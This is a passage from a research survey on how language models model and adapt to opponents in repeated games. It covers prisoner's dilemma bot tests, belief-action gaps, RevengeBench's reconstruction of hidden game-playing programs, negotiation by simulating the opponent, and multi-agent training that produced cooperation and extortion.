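| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

A random guess would identify the bot 20% of the time. The model identified the random bot little more often than that, but still gave the best move a probability of 87%. Defection is the best reply to a random player, and the model tends to defect when it is unsure.

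Defection is also the best reply to the always-cooperate and always-defect bots. The score against grim trigger must count defection as correct once the bot starts retaliating, because the model defected in most of those rounds. An agent that always defected would therefore make the best move every time against three of the bots, 97% of the time against grim trigger and never against tit-for-tat. It would average 79%, slightly above the model's 77%.

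Scoring each move separately also doesn't show how many points a player loses by provoking grim trigger. Over 30 rounds against that bot, a constant defector earns 34 points and a constant cooperator earns 90, yet this scoring counts only the defector's first move as a mistake.

### How the model lost track of tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat was the only bot against which reasoning made the model play worse. With a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating with it earns an expected 3/0.3 = 10 points, while always defecting earns 5 + 0.7/0.3 = 7.3. Yet the model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

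The model's own defections caused this. Tit-for-tat copied them, and mutual defections gradually filled the ten-round record. The bot then looked like an always-defect bot, and the model defected again. In rounds where the model identified tit-for-tat, it usually cooperated.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that when the model ended a round with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning 94.6% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the model knew. It started with the right answer about half the time and switched back and forth over dozens of sentences, so it could easily have reached the right one by chance. The evidence is clearer in one round, where the model was almost certain of tit-for-tat for about 17 sentences, then reread one of its own earlier defections and abandoned the idea within a few more sentences.

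An agent can also misidentify its opponent without reasoning badly. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect look the same. But the agent can still work out that testing the opponent is better than constant defection. If the three strategies are equally likely, it could cooperate once, defect in the next round while checking whether the opponent copies the cooperation, and then return to cooperation for good only if the opponent did. Compared with constant defection, this loses 1 point against grim trigger or always defect and gains about 3.6 against tit-for-tat, for an average gain of about half a point.

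The model's view of its opponent usually settled before its choice of move did. The median point at which its view settled was 29% of the way through the reasoning for always defect and 88% for tit-for-tat. The choice of move settled at 98%. For every bot, changes in the model's view of the opponent also predicted later changes in its choice of move better than the reverse. This suggests that the view guides the move, but the order of events alone can't prove it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose a more direct test, which would alter the model's internal state at the point where its view settles.

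They also looked for words that the model's inner layers were close to producing. In 74% of rounds, words about exploitation, such as "exploited", appeared there but not in the written reasoning. Researchers who judge opponent modelling from what a model writes may therefore miss some of it.

### Beliefs that don't reach the action

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) divides poor play into two gaps. The observation-belief gap is the difference between the truth about an opponent and the model's estimate of it. The belief-action gap is the difference between the model's move and the best move given that estimate.

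In the main experiment, three open-weight models played repeated games with two actions, called A and B, against opponents that chose A with a fixed, hidden probability. The researchers drew new payoffs between 0 and 10 for each game. They told the models to answer with a single letter, so the models couldn't reason in writing first.

The researchers estimated each model's belief by asking the model and by using a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the opponent's true probabilities from the model's internal activity. They fitted the probe on some games and tested it on others. The probe was usually more accurate than the model's own answer.

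They then calculated the best reply to the probe's estimate. If the opponent plays A with estimated probability b, and u(x, y) is the agent's payoff when it plays x and the opponent plays y, then

value of action x = b × u(x, A) + (1 − b) × u(x, B)

and the best reply is whichever action has the higher value. Choosing it would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This count includes very small gains, because the researchers compared a definite choice with the model's probabilities, and a model that gives the better action 99% still falls slightly short. Another of their figures is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play. The best reply to its decoded belief would have made up 96% of what it was missing.

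The probe itself may partly explain this result. Estimating the opponent's strategy requires little more than counting moves, and a similar formula fitted directly to the information in the prompt did nearly as well. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same gap with the beliefs that the models stated, so the models failed to use even information they could report.

Some of this failure is unrelated to the opponent. When a game's four payoffs are independent and random, there is a better action regardless of what the opponent does half the time, and the agent can choose it without predicting the opponent's move. The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best reply, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was the best reply, its probability was lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter A rather than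 the action listed first.

When Sobotka and colleagues told the models which beliefs had been decoded from them, the models changed their moves considerably but did not consistently earn higher payoffs. The researchers also shifted the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent. This moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%.

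Models can also play well without recognizing the opponent's strategy. In another experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and identifying the type took one, two or three steps of inference. Models identified the type most accurately when it took one step, and their accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance when it took three. Yet the larger models chose the best reply most often in the three-step version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type.

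Newer models have narrowed the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions and reopened in games with three.

### Responding to the length of the match

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, entered language models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Six of them began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, making 24 players. Everyone played everyone else, and then the more successful strategies gained copies:

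next number of copies ≈ current number × (strategy's average score per move ÷ average across strategies)²

The researchers rounded these numbers, kept the total at 24 and repeated the process until they had played five phases. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round and asked for a written rationale with every move. The later models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The table compares how often they cooperated with what two simple policies would earn against tit-for-tat, ignoring the 30-round limit on matches:

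| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate, expected points | Always defect, expected points | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

In the 75% tournament, Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. This result shows that Gemini used the stated chance of ending and GPT-4o mini did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros also consider it strong evidence that Gemini reasons strategically. But in matches this short, defection beats cooperation against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and any bot that ignores the other player, so Gemini had no need to recognise its opponents' strategies. In the researchers' coded sample, only 44 of Gemini's 147 rationales from this tournament discussed the opponent's strategy, which fits this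 explanation.

Longer matches test recognition better, and in them a simple program called Bayesian beat both models. It assigns probabilities to four possible opponents (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect), updates those probabilities after each move and plays the best reply to the most likely opponent. In the 10% tournament with the later models, Bayesian grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini finished with three and Gemini with two. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the final counts mean little.

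Gemini's results against grim trigger also suggest weak recognition. It cooperated on 70% of its moves against that bot, compared with 85% overall, and averaged 21.9 points per match. An agent that never defected first would have averaged about 29. There were only 20 of these matches, and match lengths vary by chance, but Gemini must have defected first in some of them.

The models' rationales consider the opponent more often than they reach a correct reply. Two language models coded the same sample of rationales and found opponent modelling in 73% and 86% of them. The stricter coder looked for an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's type, while the other accepted any reaction to past moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will". In one rationale, GPT-4o mini noted that its opponent had defected in eight of the last ten rounds, then cooperated in the hope of encouraging it to do the same,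 although the opponent was a bot that played at random.

### What cooperation rates leave out

In the largest of these comparisons, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including ten about cooperation. The opponents in the prisoner's dilemma included 13 fixed strategies. Affonso calls these deterministic, although the random player and generous tit-for-tat choose some moves by chance. The models knew that each prisoner's dilemma match would last ten rounds.

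Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after it had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The first three models clearly respond to their opponents, but a program that copies the last move would do so too. The results describe how much the models cooperate, not how many points they earn from each strategy. A calculation for four of the bots shows why that matters. Over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, some simple policies would earn:

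| Policy | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 22 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 24.75 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 9 | 26.25 |
| Best reply to a known bot | 50 | 32 | 32 | 10 | 31 |

GPT-5 Nano plays much like the first policy, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro play somewhat like the second and third, respectively. None of the first three policies requires modeling the opponent. A language model's score can be evidence that it recognized its opponents' strategies only if it averages more than 26.25 against these four bots.

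Anthropic's most capable models cooperated in every round with the bot that always cooperates. For all they knew, the bot was grim trigger, so caution could explain their cooperation in the first nine rounds, but not in the last, when defecting scores more against any opponent and the bot can't retaliate. The models may value cooperation for its own sake or may not have reasoned about the final round, and Affonso acknowledges that he can't tell which from his data.

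He also reports a 48-fold difference in overall cooperation, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The size of this difference depends partly on the opponents each model faced, because an agent that reciprocates will cooperate less in a population with more defectors. Nine of the more capable models, including Opus, played only fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played one another. The difference is still real, since GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated even after its opponent did. The nine models that faced only fixed strategies also played each combination of game and opponent just once.

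### One tactic for three bots

In one video game, a language model appeared to help even though it barely adapted. In Nair and Karim's *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a squad of five trained agents fought one scripted bot. In half of the 600 test fights, the squad acted on its training alone. In the rest, the language model Mistral 7B read a summary of the fight every five seconds and chose one of four tactics for the whole squad.

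Mistral chose to surround the bot in 83.8% of its 2,430 decisions, whichever bot it faced. The squad's win rate rose from 11% to 24% against a bot that changes tactics during the fight, and it also rose against an evasive bot. Surrounding an aggressive bot made the results worse.

An evaluator who used only the first two bots might have concluded that the model was adapting to its opponents. The obvious baseline is a squad that always surrounds the bot. The squad that took Mistral's advice had also practised each tactic in training, with extra rewards for carrying it out, so that practice, rather than Mistral's choices, may explain some of the improvement.

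### Simulating the opponent before replying

If a model can describe its opponent but doesn't act on the description, a program around the model can calculate the model's reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for repeated negotiation in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. In one game, a buyer with a private budget and a seller with a private production cost bargain over an item. In the other, two players trade resources they value differently.

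Liu and colleagues first prove that in both games, no single policy is the best reply to every opponent. For any policy, some opponent holds the agent to at most 1/M of what the best reply would earn, where M is the number of different messages the agent could send. For example, an opponent might agree to a deal only after hearing one particular phrase. Under any policy, the agent uses some phrase with probability 1/M or less, and that could be the phrase the opponent requires. Real negotiators are rarely so peculiar, so the proof gives little indication of how much a good general policy would lose in practice. The researchers therefore also tested seven styles of negotiating, such as "fully rational" and "tit-for-tat", against one another and found that none was consistently the best.

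Models often did not improve even when given the record of earlier negotiations. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times in a row, one side's average reward in the last five negotiations was usually about the same as in the first five. This is weaker evidence of a failure to adapt than the same result against a fixed bot would be, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, so if both sides learn equally well, neither earns more.

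Their method adds these steps before each move:

1. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and takes on its role.
2. The agent proposes several different strategies and writes a possible next message for each.
3. The agent plays out the rest of the negotiation after each message, with the second model standing in for the opponent.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

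When the second model is uncertain how the opponent would react, it is instructed to predict a reaction that favours the agent. This encourages the agent to try new actions, and the opponent's actual reaction then corrects the prediction.

Liu and colleagues report that the method significantly improved results over repeated negotiations. Sobotka and colleagues found that telling a model its own belief didn't reliably help. In Liu and colleagues' method, the program compares the consequences of each reply and makes the choice, so the belief is always taken into account. The result still depends on the simulated opponent behaving like the real one.

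The method imitates fictitious play, a classic procedure in which a player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. With some added randomness, this procedure guarantees low external regret in games with few actions. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, external regret is a poor guide when the opponent reacts to earlier play, as a seller who remembers being cheated last week would.

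### Recall of famous strategies

Language models' training data includes descriptions of tit-for-tat, and often of the tournaments it won. A model that identifies the strategy may be matching the moves to a familiar description, and one that cooperates with it may be repeating well-known advice. Success against tit-for-tat may therefore greatly overstate how well the model would do against a rule that nobody has written about. The test still has some value, because the model has to work out from the moves that its opponent is playing tit-for-tat.

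Payne and Alloui-Cros acknowledge that their models know the literature but give three reasons to think the models were reasoning. Random match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make a memorised answer hard to apply, the models played differently despite similar training data, and their rationales reflected what the opponent did. The third reason is the most persuasive. In one rationale, Gemini identified that its opponent was alternating between two moves and correctly predicted the next one. The other reasons are weaker because random match lengths have been part of the literature since Axelrod's second tournament, and two models can learn different things from the same training data.

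A model can also recall advice that is sound for longer matches and misapply it to a short one. In one of the few cases where Gemini cooperated in the 75% tournament, it cited tit-for-tat in its rationale as "highly effective" in repeated games. It also gave the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of the correct 1.33.

Renaming the actions is the simplest precaution against recognition. Tirapongprasert and colleagues kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and their model's reasoning raised the possibility that the opponent was using tit-for-tat, a name that did not appear in the game prompt. Affonso replaced the words with pairs of letters such as J and F, and varied the pair and the order. This prevents a preference for one letter from distorting the average, but it doesn't hide the game. A sample response from GPT-5 Nano mentioned "mutual defections" even though the options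 were J and F, presumably because the payoffs were enough to identify the game.

Changing the payoffs makes a more useful test if it also changes the best reply. One of Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma raises the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 7. Alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat then earns 7 and 0 in turn, an average of 3.5 per round, while steady cooperation still earns 3. A model that works out the consequences should therefore alternate, while one that relies on the standard advice to cooperate will keep cooperating. The published rates combine this version with nine other games, so they don't show which the models did.

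Bots with unfamiliar rules are a stronger test of adaptation. A bot could copy the agent's move from two rounds earlier, or play tit-for-tat for ten rounds and then start ignoring every third defection. A model that has only matched the bot's opening moves to a famous strategy will make predictable mistakes. Sobotka and colleagues avoid famous strategies by using random payoffs and opponents whose move probabilities are random. However, these opponents never react to the agent, so the experiment can't test the planning needed against tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

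Researchers could estimate how much recall contributes to a model's performance by comparing its results against a familiar bot and an equally difficult unfamiliar one. If the difficulty differs, the model may do worse against the unfamiliar bot simply because that bot's rule takes more rounds to detect.

### Prompts that narrow the choice

A prompt can make recognition easier by revealing what kinds of opponent to expect. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their model that it faced "a fixed opponent", which rules out a player that learns. They then listed all five types when they asked the model to identify its opponent. The list could not affect the game, but it could raise the recognition score, because choosing among five descriptions is much easier than coming up with one. Sobotka and colleagues also gave the models the two candidate strategies in the easier versions of their identification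 task.

Prompts can also mislead models. Sobotka and colleagues warned in their standard prompt that "players may adapt their strategies", although the opponents never did. A model that believed the warning would have had good reason to underweight old moves.

An evaluator can avoid supplying a list of strategies by asking the agent to predict the bot's moves, as Xie and colleagues did in their hide-and-seek game. If the bot is reactive, the evaluator should ask what the bot would do after each move the agent could make. Predicting the bot's response to a defection distinguishes always cooperate from tit-for-tat, and the evaluator can check the prediction by running the bot's code, so the agent doesn't have to defect.

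## RevengeBench: reconstructing the opponent's program

Asking a model for a bot's next move tests only a small part of the bot's rule at a time. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) had language models reconstruct the entire rule. A model watches a hidden program play a game, can write its own opponents to see how the program responds, and then submits code meant to act the same way. The score depends on how closely the code's actions match the hidden program's, and not on winning, so it measures identification separately from reward.

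### Where the hidden programs came from

The 75 hidden programs, or targets, come from *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a contest in which language models wrote game-playing programs. Eight models competed in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each. In each round, two models revised their programs, the programs played each other, and both models received the game records but could not see each other's code.

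Rahmani and colleagues used five of the six CodeClash games. They collected nearly 15,000 program files, discarded broken ones and near-copies, and kept 40 for each game. They then had these programs play one another and chose the 15 highest-rated as targets, because weaker programs often followed trivial rules, such as folding every poker hand. Each target's opponents come from the other 39 programs for its game.

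The target programs are short, with median lengths from 74 to 234 lines depending on the game. They are strong only by the standards of the contest, where the best model won no rounds against an expert human's program.

The model starts with a simple working program and has five rounds to improve it:

1. The target plays 20 opponents, and the model receives the records. It also gets a list of situations in which its current program would have acted differently from the target.
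2. The model has 30 steps, such as reading a file or running a test, to revise its program.
3. During those steps, it can write up to five opponents, called probes, and watch the target play them.

### Measuring how far apart two programs are

The researchers take games that the target played and work out what the model's program would have done in each situation. The action distance is the average difference between the two programs' choices, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. What counts as a difference depends on the game:

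| Game | What a program chooses | Distance between two choices |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | A direction for its snake | 0 if the same, 1 if not |
| Halite | Commands for the map cells it owns | Share of commanded cells where the commands differ |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 if only one program folds, otherwise based on the bet sizes |
| RoboCode | A tank's speed, firing power and three turning rates | Average difference across the five settings, each as a share of its range |
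| RobotRumble | Move or attack, and a direction, for each robot | 0.5 for a robot with only the wrong direction, 1 for one with the wrong type of action |

The poker distance uses a logarithmic scale. If the target has 1,000 chips and raises by 100, a program that raises by 90 is at a distance of 0.015, one that checks is at 0.67, and one that folds is at 1.

The final score compares the model's program with the starting program:

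score = 1 − D_min / D_0

Here D_0 is the starting program's action distance, and D_min is the lowest distance the model reached in any round. Suppose the starting program picks a different direction from the target in 12 of 20 BattleSnake moves, so D_0 is 0.6. Over five rounds, the model's distances are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20. Its score is 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 75%. If the last round counted instead of the best one, the score would be 67%. Depending on the model, the final program was worse than the best one on 16% to 55% of the targets.

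All the situations come from the target's own games. If the model's program played the games itself, it could get a low distance by staying in situations where the right action is obvious.

### How much the models recovered

Using the same basic tools, twelve models closed between 34% (GPT OSS 120B) and 72% (GPT-5) of the initial distance. GPT-5.5, at a low reasoning setting, reconstructed seven targets almost perfectly, closing at least 99% of the distance for each.

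GPT-5.5 did better still with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, which lowered its average distance from 0.15 to 0.12. A high reasoning setting lowered it further to 0.08, for a score of 83%. The ranking of the twelve therefore depends partly on the tools and settings, and models available in mid-2026 could already score above 72%.

Scores varied widely between games. Most models closed more than 60% of the distance in poker, while scores in RobotRumble ranged from 5% to 72%. In Halite, GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and GPT-5 scored 61%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers ran another model, Gemma 4 31B, five times on every target, it did well or badly on much the same targets each time in poker and BattleSnake, with average rank correlations between runs of 0.84 and 0.88. The correlations were 0.32 in RoboCode, 0.23 in RobotRumble and 0.14 in Halite.

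Rahmani and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between how well a target plays and how hard it is to reconstruct. This is plausible, because a strong program can follow a simple rule. But they could easily have missed a real link, because the difficulty estimates are noisy in three of the five games and the targets are all near the top of the ratings. In RoboCode, the best and worst targets are only 79 rating points apart, so the better one should win about 61% of the games between them.

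The scores also depend on how far the starting program is from the target. As a check, the researchers drew five random programs from the same pool for each target and recorded the closest one's distance from it. In RoboCode, this distance averaged 0.10. GPT-5's code was closer, at 0.08, but code from the other three models in the comparison had distances of 0.16 to 0.19. Judging from the published scores and distances, the starting program's distance in RoboCode was about 0.29, so the closest of five random programs would score roughly 65%, while Gemma 4 31B scored 34%. A single random program would score less than 65% on average.

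The models never saw the code of the pool programs, so they couldn't submit one of them. But some tank programs evidently behave much alike. Since only a model's best round counts, it could probably get a fairly high RoboCode score by submitting a different typical tank program in each round. As with the rock-heavy population in rock-paper-scissors, the evaluator needs to know how well a good generic answer would do. In the other four games, the closest of the five random programs had an average distance of 0.24 to 0.57, and all four models did better.

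### Watching and probing

Designing a good probe is an ability in itself. To see how the target's snake moves out of a corner, a model has to write an opponent whose play will drive the snake there, because it can't set up the position directly. In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 wrote a cautious opponent that avoided walls, so that games would last longer and reveal more of the target's rule. GPT-5.4 mini often submitted an opponent that stood still. Some models also wasted probes on code that did not run.

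To measure what probing adds, the researchers had four models repeat the task without it. These are the average action distances, first with watching only and then with probes:

| Game | GPT-5 | DeepSeek v4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| Halite | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.36 |
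| Poker | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.12 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| RoboCode | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.20 → 0.19 |
| RobotRumble | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 0.31 → 0.33 |

DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, with an average reduction of 0.052. GPT-5 gained 0.013, and the other two models gained almost nothing on average. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that probing helps models that are strong enough to use it.

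The evidence for this is weak. Across all 20 combinations of model and game, the average gain from probing was 0.013, only slightly more than its standard error of about 0.010. DeepSeek's gain in poker may come from a single target. The spread of its watching-only distances in poker is about what it would be if one of the 15 programs had failed completely, with a distance of 1, and the other 14 had done as well as the programs it wrote with probes.

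Earlier work found a clearer benefit from active testing. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o infer hidden rules, such as a program that turns a list of numbers into a single number. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples when it only received them, but kept improving when it could choose its own inputs. It did worse when the researchers gave it those same inputs and outputs as ready-made examples, so part of the benefit came from designing the tests, which made the model check its own hypothesis.

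That may explain why probing added so little in RevengeBench. Even without probes, a model receives 20 new games in each round and a list of its program's mistakes, so it is already testing its hypothesis. Five more games against opponents it designed can't add much unless they reach situations that the other 20 missed.

Repeated revision seems to matter more. *RevengeBench* also includes a simplified version of the method from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, which generates many candidate programs and gives more weight to those that fit the observed actions. In this version, a model writes five programs independently and submits the best fit, with a slight preference for shorter code. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this method, compared with 0.16 when it watched the opponent and revised one program over five rounds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the five programs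 were based on only one round of games.

### Using the reconstructed code to win

An accurate reconstruction should help a player choose a better reply. To test this, Rahmani and colleagues had five language models write programs to beat 20 of the targets, in every game except poker. Each model had five rounds of 30 games and could revise its program after each round. It received either the reconstructed code, the target's real code, or no information about the target.

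All five models won more often with the reconstructed code than with no information, and even more often with the real code. The researchers used only the five best-reconstructed targets in each game, so a typical reconstruction would probably help less.

The weaker players benefited most from having the target's code. The code helped GPT-5 a lot in the first round, but less as GPT-5 learned to beat the targets without it. DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved little by themselves, so the code still helped them in round five.

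The researchers also report that each model gained most against the targets it had found hardest to beat without the code. Part of this pattern results from calculating the gain as the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it. An unlucky result without the code makes the gain look larger, and a model that already wins 95% of its games can gain at most 5 percentage points.

Weak models may also have benefited from using the code they received as a template, since it was a working program for the game and often better than anything they could write. Giving them an equally good program from a different player would show how much of the gain came from knowing the opponent.

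*CodeClash* offers some evidence that access to the code isn't enough. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues let three models read their opponents' programs from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read them in 99% of rounds and its win rate fell by 1.8 points, while GPT-5 read them in only 13% of rounds and its win rate rose by 7.8 points.

In hide-and-seek, by contrast, correct information about the opponent helped a strong model a great deal. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from recorded matches. It chose the best action in 67% of them when it used its own estimate of what the opponent expected it to do, and in 96% when it was given the opponent's true expectation. Such information is easier to use in a game with two actions than in CodeClash, where the player has to write a better program.

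### What a close match can miss

Because each target is a program, the researchers can check a reconstruction against the target's behaviour in any situation. They don't have to rely on a model's description of its opponent, or infer from the model's winnings that it understood the opponent. But they check only the situations that come up when the target plays other programs from the pool.

For example, a program that always cooperates would be at a distance of 0 from grim trigger if none of the target's opponents ever defected. A rule that applies in 1% of situations can change the distance by at most 0.01, even if it determines the outcome of the game. Probes don't guarantee that a model will find such rules, either. If a bot changes its behaviour only after one particular sequence of ten moves, with two options each, a player may have to try all 1,024 sequences to find it.

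The distance can also exaggerate a difference between programs. If a snake in open space can safely go left or up, two programs that break the tie differently are at a distance of 1 for that move, though the choice may not affect the game.

A high score is also not evidence of online adaptation. The model can study 100 recorded games, run tests and rewrite its code before it submits a final answer, and it loses no points if a probe provokes the target. An agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has to learn about its opponent while its mistakes count toward its score. The targets also don't hide their rules or change when a model probes them.

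GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it was one of the eight models that wrote programs for CodeClash. The researchers drew their candidate programs from all the contestants, so GPT-5 was probably reconstructing some of its own.

### Earlier ways of inferring an opponent's rule

The idea of reconstructing an opponent's rule is much older than language models. In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) treated the opponent in a repeated game as a finite automaton, a machine that switches between a limited number of internal states. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Their agent inferred the automaton from the opponent's moves, then computed its best strategy against it.

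Later researchers trained neural networks to predict behaviour without writing out a rule. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on simulated agents that moved around small grids with walls and objects. The network summarised a few of an agent's past episodes as a short list of numbers, which it used to predict the agent's next step and the object it would choose. One experiment tested the network on new agents of three kinds it had been trained on: blind agents, sighted agents without memory, and sighted agents with memory. The network distinguished the three kinds. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, which followed walls in opposite directions.

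The 2018 network only observed agents that were each alone in a grid, so it had no opponent to probe or beat. It also needed training on many similar agents before it could recognise a new one. The language models in RevengeBench had no such training on the pool and relied on prior knowledge of games and programming. Their answers are also programs that a person can read and run against a new opponent, while the network produced only predictions.

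## Agents trained against a mix of scripted and learning players

The programs in RevengeBench follow fixed rules, but many real opponents learn about an agent while it learns about them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against both scripted bots and other learning agents. They found that the learning agents cooperated with one another only if they also trained against scripted bots. PopRL trained on a similar mix, but in rock-paper-scissors, where players have nothing to gain by cooperating.

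### The pool of opponents

In this version of the game, each player earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. A match lasts 100 rounds.

The scripted bots follow tabular policies. A tabular policy is a list of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Several classic strategies can be written this way:

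| Policy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the bot cooperated | Only the other player cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A possible random draw | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Weis and colleagues draw all five numbers at random between 0 and 1, so most of their bots look like the last row. A learning agent plays half its matches against these bots and half against another learner. It isn't told which kind of opponent it faces and must work it out from the moves.

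In a long match, constant cooperation scores higher than constant defection against only about 7% of bot policies drawn this way, because cooperating helps only if it makes the bot much more likely to cooperate in return. So the learners can't have become cooperative just because cooperation usually works against the bots.

### Predicting, simulating and improving

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. Their own, predictive policy improvement, relies on a small recurrent network that predicts everything that happens in a match, including the agent's own moves. It works like this:

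1. Train the network on 200,000 matches between random tabular policies.
2. Before each move in a new match, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, both after cooperating and after defecting.
3. Shift the agent's choice towards the action with the better simulated result.
4. After 20,000 matches, add them to the record and train a fresh network on all the matches so far.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 30 phases in total.

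The shift in step 3 follows the formula

probability of action a ∝ p(a) × exp(β × Q(a))

where p(a) is the probability with which the network expects the agent to choose a, Q(a) is the average simulated payoff after a, and β controls the size of the shift. Once the network has retrained on the improved play, it predicts that play, and the next phase improves on it further. The simulations also include the opponent's likely reactions, so the agent can find out that a defection will provoke retaliation before it tries one.

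The other method, A2C, is standard reinforcement learning. It makes moves more likely if they led to better results than expected, and it doesn't simulate future moves.

### What happened without the bots

With the mixed pool, learners trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues then made two changes to the training, and both led to mutual defection.

In one comparison, each agent trained only against another learner, with no bots. Agents using predictive policy improvement defected, but random moves had also replaced their initial matches between tabular policies, so either change could have caused the defection. A2C agents also defected, and A2C has no such initial training, so removing the bots was enough to cause defection with that method.

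In the other comparison, the researchers kept the bots but told the agent who it was playing, by giving it a bot's five probabilities at the start of the match, or a blank if the opponent was a learner. The agents learned to cooperate only when they had to identify their opponents from the moves, so variety among opponents was not enough.

Weis and colleagues attribute this to the need to identify the opponent. An agent that doesn't know its opponent has to adjust its play during the match as evidence comes in, using only the network's memory. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network's weights stay the same. An agent that knows the bot's probabilities can instead look up a reply and treat matches against learners as a separate problem, in which it learns to defect.

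### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To test this explanation, they trained agents in separate stages. An agent that trained only against tabular bots learned to identify new bots and moved towards the best reply within a match, so it adapted well by the standard of a bot test.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other player's best option while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose a bot cooperates with probability 5/7 after its opponent cooperates, and never after its opponent defects. A player who always cooperates with it earns 5/7 − 2/7 = 0.43 points per round, while the bot earns 5/7 + 2 × 2/7 = 1.29. If the player always defects, both soon earn 0. The best response is to cooperate, even though the bot earns three times as much, so an agent that reliably finds the best response will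 give in to anyone who plays this way.

The agent that learned extortion through predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9 points per round, more than its victim but less than the 1 point each player gets from mutual cooperation. In the A2C version, the exploiter earned about 1.25. Its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complex trick that works on that particular victim.

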